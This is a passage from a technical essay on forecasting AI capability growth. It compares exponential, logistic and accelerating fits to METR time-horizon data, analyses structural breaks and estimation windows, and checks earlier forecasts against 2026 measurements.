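where t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which y gains the most per month. At that date y is exactly half of L. Long before it, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)).

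Let f = y/L be the share of the ceiling reached so far. Rearranging the solution gives e^(k(t − t₀)) = f/(1 − f), so the exponential is higher than the logistic curve by a factor of 1/(1 − f). In natural logarithms,

gap = −ln(1 − f)

The table assumes an initial doubling time of four months.

| Share of ceiling | Gap, log units | Gap, doublings | Months since 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0 |
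| 30% | 0.36 | 0.51 | 8 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 13 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 2.32 | 21 |

METR's typical measurement error is about 0.5 doublings per model. A logistic curve falls that far below its early exponential trend only at about 30% of its ceiling, when fewer than two doublings remain.

A forecaster also has to estimate the original exponential from the same points, which hides more of the bend. Suppose twelve models come out three months apart and the newest is halfway to the ceiling. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of the original 4, and stays within 0.35 doublings of the true curve across these points. With independent scatter of 0.5 doublings, even a test designed for this exact bend would detect it at the 5% level in only about one series in six. Yet the line would be nearly five times too high a year after the newest model, and 27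 times too high after two years.

Real ceilings can be even harder to detect, because growth may not slow as gradually as the logistic formula assumes. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) replace the formula's factor 1 − y/L with one that stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling. Growth is purely exponential up to that point, so a forecaster with unlimited noise-free data from before it could infer only that the ceiling is at least twice the current level. The spread of a technology could follow such a curve if early adopters behave differently from later ones.

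Sandberg and colleagues also simulated 500 noisy series from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Each had five points, the last at 27% of the ceiling. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are weak evidence that five points can locate the ceiling, because the method assumed at the start that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, so the average estimate would have been about 1 even if the data had contained no information.

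The ceiling of a fitted S-curve is often too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect early slowing. The review *Forecasting* also warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

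Even a visible bend may not mean that a ceiling is near. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into a lockdown. In their model, any lockdown bends the curve, but after a weak one cases still grow exponentially, only more slowly. The 95% interval ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and the estimated chance of a peak was 26%. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the estimate was wrong. Considerable uncertainty remained even when they fitted the model to complete, noise-free data generated by the model itself.

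### Four curves through METR's data

A 2026 Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's current data. Unlike METR's two-step method, it estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

On this ability scale, a straight line means exponential growth in time horizons. The other curves were a quadratic, which allows growth to speed up, a power law, which can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data, measured as summed log probabilities, differed by about 6 points at most. If the scores come from leaving out one task result at a time, as is usual, they are a weak test of the trend, because an AI model's other results already show how able it is.

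The forecasts differ much more. The table shows when the time horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
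| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential and the quadratic reach the one-month threshold ten months apart and the 125-year threshold 31 months apart. The two thresholds are separated by 10.6 doublings, all far beyond the data. Each interval also holds only if its curve is right. A forecaster who can't choose among the first three curves needs a range from mid-2028 to late 2033 for the 125-year threshold, plus some probability that it is never reached.

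The intervals would be too narrow even if the curve's shape were known, because the reanalysis treats the human completion times as exact. It also fits a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data barely change the prior estimate of that date.

The fitted power law showed acceleration, but that does not rule out a ceiling. A power law bends the same way throughout, while an S-curve can grow quickly at first and slow down later. A METR researcher said that data back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential or a slightly accelerating power law. When the reanalysis added the older models, the scores differed by only about 3 points, although a single smooth curve did not fit a kink in the longer series well.

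Disagreement about the level of the time horizon affects the forecast dates less than the choice of curve does. The reanalysis puts the newest model's 80% time horizon at about 5 minutes on a random task of a given length, while METR's figure is 42 minutes, and METR researchers dispute the lower number. Replacing the 50% criterion with the reanalysis's strict 80% one delays the date when the horizon reaches 125 years by about two years for the exponential and one year for the quadratic. Both delays are smaller than the difference between the two curves' dates.

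### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the results of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, on METR's older task suite. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. They report that METR's logistic fit had put it far in the future.

The date depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, while METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the time horizons. With squared errors in minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute time horizon counts more than six times as much as a 100% error on GPT-4's 5.4-minute one. The most recent models therefore determine nearly the whole curve.

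The four record-setting models of 2025 show why such a fit produces an inflection point. On METR's newer suite, their time horizons rose from 60 to 320 minutes. A straight line rising by 28 minutes a month passes within 9 minutes of all four, while an exponential misses by up to 36 minutes. But the exponential's largest error is about 0.3 doublings, well within measurement error. Extended backwards, the straight line reaches zero in December 2024, when models already had time horizons of many minutes, so it can't describe the whole series.

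Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR did not fit its curve to minimize errors in minutes. They also report an error of 2,875 for a more flexible exponential model, which includes a simple exponential as a limiting case. Extra flexibility cannot make the best possible fit worse, so its higher error must come from the fitting method.

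Their main argument for a plateau is a model with two components:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability comes from scaling up data and model size, and reasoning comes from training models to work through problems step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each follows a logistic curve, with an estimated inflection point of November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base capability was levelling off just as reasoning became the main source of growth, so the two curves in sequence looked like one long exponential.

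Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of logistic curves with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In between, its percentage growth rate can only fall, because each component slows down in turn. The theorem therefore does not explain the faster growth since 2024 in METR's data. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up only because it adds 1 to the reasoning term, which allows reasoning to become a new source of growth.

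Later measurements count strongly against the single logistic curve. Its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, and the curve's typical error is only about five minutes, so the ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. Adjusting for the newer suite, where GPT-5's time horizon is 1.6 times as long, would raise the ceiling to about seven hours. Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to rule the curve out, but by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newest suite.

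A straight line through the four 2025 models, extended to mid-November 2026, gives 11 hours, and an exponential through them gives 46. The measured value of 27 hours lies between the two, so it does not clearly confirm the exponential. The comparison is also rough because the suite changed.

The two-component forecast has been tested for less time, because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found in November counts against an early plateau, but an average over many models could hide a slowdown in the last few months. Continued growth would not refute the two-component model, because Ge and colleagues say that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could sustain the exponential. They leave it to others to judge whether one is likely.

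They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and their own model as an alternative to it. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, makes a stronger claim in its title, that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The fits support only the more cautious claim. In its list of frequently asked questions, METR objects to logistic fits because small differences in early data give very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that a ceiling is far away.

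### The case for acceleration

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a measure that grows much faster than METR's. The new measure compares AI models with the people METR hired to time the tasks, who often failed them too. METR's fitted curve for these people gives a 50% time horizon of 98 minutes and a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks.

The human-relative time horizon is the task length at which an AI model stops being more reliable than these people. In the notation of METR's logistic curve, with subscript A for the AI model and P for people,

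log₂ H = (α_A − α_P) / (β_A − β_P)

GPT-5's human-relative time horizon was about 4.5 hours. Human-relative time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for 50% time horizons over the same period.

The proposal also compares an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Under AICc, the hyperbola got 99% of the weight for the human-relative measure. For METR's 50% time horizon, it got 45% and the exponential got 55%. Because AICc penalizes the hyperbola for its extra parameter, the hyperbola must have fitted that series slightly better than the exponential did. These comparisons leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the weights are sensitive to which models are included.

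Much of the difference between the two measures comes from the formula, which divides by the gap between the slopes β. If an AI model's slope steadily approaches the human one, H goes to infinity even if progress does not speed up. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people, and its human-relative time horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released days earlier, had a horizon of 440 minutes. If the gap between the slopes were 0.04 instead of 0.02, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be about 15 months.

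METR considers its human success rates weak evidence because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. If people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 39 minutes. The date at which AI surpasses people at every task length, according to the hyperbola, would move only from September to December 2026. But extending the trend in the slopes instead gives about 2029, so the date depends more on which quantity is extrapolated than on how well people perform.

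A more general argument for acceleration does not depend on this measure. If AI eventually matches everything skilled people can do, and people can complete projects of any length given enough time, then AI would succeed more than half the time at every task length, and its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential is finite at every date, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before AI reached that level.

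The argument's weak point is its assumption that people have an infinite time horizon. An AI model that exactly matched METR's participants would have a time horizon of 98 minutes. Better incentives would raise that figure, but even motivated experts fail at many long and difficult projects. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the acceleration will begin or how strong it will be.

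In a METR note, a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper calls the argument good but points out that it settles little. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Changing this parameter can move the forecast date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

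To see why, take a simplified version in which each doubling takes q times as long as the one before and the next one takes D months. If q is below 1, infinitely many doublings take D/(1 − q) months in total. In the table, the starting value is five hours and D is four months.

| q | To 160 hours (5 doublings) | To about 80 working years (15 doublings) | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 22 months | 86 months | Never |
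| 1.00 | 20 months | 60 months | Never |
| 0.95 | 18 months | 43 months | 80 months |
| 0.90 | 16 months | 32 months | 40 months |

In the earlier example of twelve models, a fall in the doubling time from 167 to 108 days, equivalent to a q of about 0.945, was about one standard error of the bend. Even if the twelve models gave a perfectly exponential fit, all four values in the table would be within two standard errors. Errors in the estimated human times for the longest tasks could also look like a small change in q.

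Some tests for acceleration can't distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, defines superexponential growth as a positive third derivative of capability C, but an exponential e^(kt) also has a positive third derivative, k³e^(kt). A ratio from the same paper, C‴C/(C′C″), works better because it equals 1 for any exponential and 3 for the hyperbola 1/(T − t). However, a third derivative is hard to estimate from a dozen noisy points, and Orban tested the detection method only on simulated data, where it raised false alarms in 5% of cases with low noise and 15% with high noise.

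### Arguments from mechanism

METR's data rule out some curves. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than either growth by a fixed number of minutes per year or a hyperbola. The near-tie between the exponential and the hyperbola in the later comparison suggests that the second result depends on which models are included. The data show fast recent growth on METR's tasks, but whether that growth will level off or speed up depends mostly on its causes.

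One argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models to reason. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Spending on a new method can multiply quickly only while it is a small part of the total. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year, so that estimate did not yet show a slowdown.

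The opposing argument is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this inside one company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

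After doubling, the rate of AI progress will keep rising only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce a larger improvement next time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step has become much stronger. For the second step, the doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents extra labour from helping much, though such a shortage could still appear later.

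The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. If reinforcement learning is the cause, a curve fitted to METR's software tasks could keep accelerating while progress on work that is harder to check did not.

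## What if the process behind the series changes?

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates a series, such as a growth rate that doubles and stays at the new level. After a break, keeping the older observations biases the estimate of current growth, while dropping them makes the estimate noisier. With a dozen points, the added noise can cause more error than the bias would.

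### The trade-off for a slope

Suppose a random walk has drift d₁ for its first v₁ changes and d₂ for its last v₂. Each change also has random noise with standard deviation K. The forecaster knows when the drift shifted and needs to estimate d₂.

The average of the v₂ recent changes has no bias, so its expected squared error is just its variance:

K²/v₂

The average of all the changes has a smaller variance but mixes the two drifts. If Δ = d₂ − d₁ is the size of the break, its expected squared error is

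(v₁Δ/(v₁ + v₂))² + K²/(v₁ + v₂)

Using all the data is better when this second error is smaller, which requires

(v₁Δ/(v₁ + v₂))² < K²/v₂ − K²/(v₁ + v₂)

The right-hand side simplifies to K²v₁/(v₂(v₁ + v₂)). Dividing both sides by (v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² and taking square roots gives

|Δ| < K√(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is now the standard error of the difference between the average changes before and after the break. A break, like any other extra parameter, is therefore worth estimating only if its true size exceeds its standard error.

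With eight changes before the break, four after it and K = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × √(1/8 + 1/4), or about 0.31. Suppose these are quarterly changes in the logarithm of a time horizon, measured in doublings, and the old doubling time was 196 days, equivalent to 0.47 doublings a quarter. Dropping the first eight changes would help only if growth sped up to a doubling time of less than 118 days.

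The table shows the typical error in the estimated drift for breaks of different sizes. The last column gives the chance that a test at the 5% level detects the break, if the forecaster knows both K and the break date.

| Change in drift | Error, all 12 changes | Error, last 4 changes | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 5% (false alarm) |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 17% |
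| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 80% |

If the old data are dropped, the error can't rise above 0.25, but if they are kept, it can grow without limit because the bias increases with the size of the break. That is a reason to prefer the short window when a large break is plausible, even without proof of one.

Forecasters can also give the old data partial weight. Without a break, the best estimate weights every change equally, so the first eight get two thirds of the total weight. For a break exactly at the threshold, the best weight for those eight is one third, and the typical error falls from 0.25 to 0.20. But forecasters need to know the size of the break to choose that weight.

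If the noise is mostly measurement error around a trend line, smaller breaks are worth modelling. For twelve quarterly points with an independent scatter of 0.5 doublings and a bend at the eighth point, a break is worth modelling if it changes the growth rate by more than 0.18 doublings a quarter. Growth would have to speed up from a doubling time of 196 days to less than 141.

### Breaks that matter but cannot be detected

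A test at the 5% level rejects a constant drift when the estimated change is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the random-walk example this cut-off is 0.60, nearly twice the change at which the old data start to harm the forecast. If the forecaster must estimate K from the same twelve changes, the cut-off rises to 0.68. Failing to find a significant break is therefore weak evidence that using the whole series is safe.

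Breaks that pass the test look larger than they are. If the true change is 0.31, an estimate must be at least 0.60 to be significant, so every significant estimate with the correct sign is at least about twice the true change.

A forecaster who cares about accuracy could use a looser cut-off. On average, the square of an estimated change exceeds the square of the true change by one squared standard error. Correcting for this moves the cut-off to √2 standard errors, or 0.43 in the example. AIC implies the same cut-off for one extra parameter in a large sample. This looser cut-off would detect more of the breaks that matter, but it would also find a break in 16% of series that have none.

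These figures all assume that the forecaster knows the break date from other evidence. More often, the forecaster tries several dates and keeps the one with the largest difference between the two sides. A series of twelve changes has seven possible break dates if each side must have at least three changes. Testing all seven at the 5% level gives a false alarm in nearly 20% of unbroken series. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the largest difference would have to exceed roughly 2.5 standard errors.

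Choosing a start date by eye has the same effect. Someone who fits a line "since 2024" because the recent points on a chart rise steeply has searched for a break without counting the other dates they passed over.

Formal methods for dating breaks in a series usually need more data than AI series provide. *On predictability of ultra short AR(1) sequences* (Dokuchaev and Hin, 2016) states that the widely used Bai–Perron method requires at least ten observations on each side of the break. That is at least twenty in total, and METR's series has eleven frontier models.

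### Autoregressive models with a break

Pesaran and Timmermann study autoregressive models with one break at a known date and look for the estimation window that minimizes the one-step-ahead forecast error. They find that the best window depends on the size of the break, its direction and which parameters it affects.

Including pre-break data often reduces variance but adds bias. Sometimes, though, it reduces both. Suppose φ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. With twelve observations from after the break and an estimated mean, the estimate of φ averages only about 0.29 because of small-sample bias. Adding observations from the earlier, more persistent period raises the estimate towards the true value. If φ had risen from 0.5 to 0.8 instead, the old observations would lower the estimate further and make the bias worse.

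When the break is small, old data can reduce the bias whether φ rose or fell, because a longer window has less small-sample bias. If φ fell, old data can reduce the bias even when the break is large.

Pesaran and Timmermann also give a formula, from earlier work by Fuller, for the forecast error of an AR(1) without a break. If the last value is y_T, the mean is μ and there are T observations, the expected squared error is approximately

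σ²(1 + 1/T) + (1 − φ²)(y_T − μ)²/T

Averaged over all possible last values, it is σ²(1 + 2/T). Cutting the window from twelve observations to four raises this from 1.17σ² to 1.5σ², so the typical error increases by about 13%. If the last value is two standard deviations from the mean, however, the squared error rises from 1.42σ² to 2.25σ², and the typical error by 26%. Short windows therefore cost most when the latest observation is unusual, which is also when forecasters are most likely to suspect a break. (The formula is rough at four observations.)

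A break in the mean can also make shocks seem to last longer than they do. If the level of a series jumps up once and stays there, the values before the jump all lie below the overall mean and those after it all lie above. These two long runs look like persistence, so an AR(1) fitted to the whole series may give a φ close to 1 even if every other shock fades immediately.

Dokuchaev and Hin studied series of only four to six observations with one break at an unknown date. They compared four ways of forecasting the next value, with at least 100,000 simulated series for each setting. One was an ideal forecast that used the true post-break φ. Another fitted an AR(1) by least squares and ignored the break. The other two were fixed filters, which take a weighted sum of past values without estimating anything from the series, and one of them also smoothed the data. The results below are for values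 of φ between 0 and 1, using one of their filter settings.

| Observations | True φ known | Fitted AR(1) | Smoothed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.346 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.377 | 0.347 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.353 | 0.348 |

The smoothed filter's error was 22% smaller than the fitted model's with four observations, but only 1% smaller with six. The fitted model improved with more data, while the filter's error hardly changed.

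Dokuchaev and Hin conclude that such series have some predictability, but much of the gain probably comes from not estimating φ. If the true values of φ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who always sets φ to 0.5 would have an error of about 0.32 with four observations, lower than that of either the fitted model or the filter. This forecaster uses outside knowledge of the likely range of φ, and four observations can't improve much on that knowledge.

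### Doubling times by start date

METR's estimated growth rate depends heavily on when the estimation window begins. METR gives these doubling times in days for its old and new task suites, with 95% intervals where available.

| Models since | Old suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth is faster in later windows on both suites, so the January revision did not create the pattern. The new figures are 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings per year. But the three windows overlap, with the recent models in all of them, so these are not separate measurements. The since-2023 line also averages growth from before and after any break in 2024. A smoothly accelerating curve would produce the same pattern.

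Choosing a start date also cannot distinguish a change in slope from a one-off jump. A jump raises the level once and leaves later growth unchanged, but it inflates the growth rate estimated from a window that includes it. A jump of 1.5 doublings adds 0.125 doublings a quarter to the average of twelve quarterly changes and three times as much, 0.375, to the average of the last four.

METR's data do contain something like a jump. On the new suite, the time horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. It then doubled every 80 days, reaching 60 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. After that it doubled every 113 days, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These two doubling times are too uncertain to tell apart, but the fastest growth in this comparison came before 2025, and the 89-day figure includes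 that growth.

Part of that jump may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. It would make a steady rise in ability look like a burst of growth during 2024 when ability is measured in minutes.

### Epoch AI's search for breaks

Other measures also sped up, so the scale of minutes can't fully explain the acceleration. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four series: its Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

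For each series, Epoch fitted eight models, including a single line, a line with one possible break, and several accelerating curves. It then compared them in rolling hindcasts, mainly by their error over the next six months.

On the first three series, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Epoch found that reasoning models started from a higher level and that their trend was two to three times as steep. The finding held under four ways of choosing the data points, from record-setting models only to all the main numbered releases.

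Splitting the models by type relies on a known change in how companies train models, so it avoids the false alarms that come from searching every possible date for a break. But Epoch proposed the split after reasoning models had already done well. It also notes that several other changes happened within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used while models answer questions.

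The hindcasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Those for METR's series begin in January 2024, and only about four separate six-month periods fit between then and Epoch's April 2026 report. Several accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, and Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single trend line gave the best forecasts. Epoch suggests that the skills companies have recently trained for may not help much on this test, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. As in the table of detection chances above, failing to find one in so short a series is only weak evidence that growth stayed the same.

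nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), breaks down Epoch's index by company. The slope of the overall frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but this was an acceleration in OpenAI's models, which then set most of the records. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The frontier as a whole has therefore sped up about twofold, not fourfold.

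A frontier series can hide a change in the process behind it because it records only the best model at each date. When the lead passes from one company to another, the series switches to the new leader's trend, and a forecaster may mistake the switch for a change in every company's progress.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns the later of these two breaks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. AECI rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as it had over the previous twelve months.

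Mowshowitz reports the more exact figure as about 1.9 times, up from about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 would make sense if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with methods OpenAI already had. nostalgebraist suggests that the break may be the speed-up from large-scale reasoning training, arriving about a year later. But METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, outside readers cannot settle the question from AECI alone.

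The two explanations lead to different forecasts, but a series with one break fits both. A new training method raises the growth rate once, and growth then continues at the new rate until something else changes. If AI assistance is the cause, better models could raise the rate again.

Earlier data from Anthropic show how much the size of a break depends on its date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two estimates Anthropic made when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

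| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by less than three months hardly changes the slope before it but more than doubles the slope after it. The higher slope is based only on the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, when the score rose by about 8 points, so it is a single large increase expressed as an annual rate.

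Six more months of data supported the longer window. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that in November, METR's trend line for the period after the break had a slope of about 29 points a year. This is almost exactly the figure from the earlier break date and less than half the figure from the later one. The comparison is not fully independent, because METR's line includes some of the same models.

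Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not changed. The internal models count against that, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. If the old slope was about 15.6 points a year, this version predicts a gain of about 25 points over the coming year, compared with 29 for a change in slope alone. The data can't distinguish these two cases, but the choice between them makes little difference to a one-year forecast.

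### A kink in pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss, measured as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected line segments to the losses of thirteen of these models, starting with GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by more in nine months after the break (0.12) than in the three years before it (0.07).

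A sevenfold change is much harder to explain by noise than the twofold changes in other series. The uncertainty is mainly about what the change means for the future, since the observations at the new rate span less than a year.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress in a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the slow period and the fast one are both unrepresentative, and the average over the whole record would be a better guide. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one.

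If the break comes from a backlog, dropping the pre-break data would be a mistake, even though the break is real and easy to detect. The rule for choosing a window assumes that the new drift will last, but the backlog will run out, and after that neither segment's slope applies.

The break also does not appear in every measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while two capability measures, ECI (Epoch's index) and MCI, do not. METR suggests that AI models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, better pretraining need not raise capability scores by a matching amount. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

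Loss curves from other companies could help show whether the kink is specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's chief science officer published that company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) the day before METR's note. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A break in loss is therefore a different event from a break caused by reasoning training, even if both make models more capable.

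### What happened to the forecasts

We can test the competing windows against the time horizons that METR measured in 2026. In early 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. METR's long-run data implied a doubling time of about seven months, while growth since 2024 suggested about four.

By 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The 27-hour result should be compared with the trend on the day that model came out, which could be some weeks before METR published the result. The table therefore gives forecasts for two possible release dates, starting from one hour on 24 February 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out.

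| Doubling time | 30 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 7 hours | 8 hours |
| Four months | 28 hours | 37 hours |

The four-month forecast was much closer than the seven-month forecast, which was too low by a factor of at least three. The increase from one hour to 27 hours is about 4.8 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 4.0 to 4.4 months over the period.

METR changed its tasks twice between those two measurements, so some of the rise could come from the new tasks. The January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. For the seven-month forecast to hold, the newest suite would have to give time horizons three to four times as long as the original suite for the same model. Errors in human completion times could add to the difference. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error could change horizons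 by a factor of 2.3. Measurement changes could therefore explain much of the gap between forecast and outcome, but they could explain all of it only if they all acted in the same direction.

A second test starts from January 2026, when METR published its three doubling times. Extrapolating each one from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 gives the following forecasts.

| Window | Doubling time | 30 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
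|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 28 hours | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 60 hours | 89 hours |

The reported 27 hours is closest to the middle window's forecast for either date. But the long window's forecast was off by only 0.5 to 0.75 doublings, about the size of METR's measurement error for a single model, so this test can't distinguish between the two windows. The shortest window overshot by 1.1 to 1.7 doublings. Measurement error at both ends and the new suite might only just account for an overshoot that large.

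Neither the longest nor the shortest window did well in both tests. Forecasts based on every model since 2019 missed most of the growth after early 2025, and forecasts based only on models since 2024 overstated the growth after late 2025. By contrast, in the cost data for 53 technologies, longer windows generally gave better forecasts, but two overlapping tests on one series are too few to establish a general rule for AI.

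Cotra's January forecast fell between the long-run trend and the since-2023 trend, as partial weighting would produce. The median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, roughly a quarter of the way on a logarithmic scale from the long-run trend to the 42 hours that the since-2023 trend implied. The 27 hours reported in November, with about six weeks of the year left, was within the forecast's 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours.

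In February, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 looked like evidence of a new break. A forecaster who restarted the trend from 12 hours would have predicted 42 to 55 hours for the autumn dates with the 131-day doubling time, or 28 to 33 hours with the slower 196-day one. All four figures are above the reported 27 hours. At least part of the February jump above the earlier trend had therefore disappeared, as would happen if the 12-hour estimate was too high or Opus 4.6 was unusually far ahead of the trend.

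## What can be forecast from a few years of AI incident counts?

METR's time horizons scatter around a trend partly because METR can't measure them exactly. Incident counts would scatter even if editors recorded every case perfectly, because incidents happen at random times.

### Random noise in counts

If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution:

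P(k incidents) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

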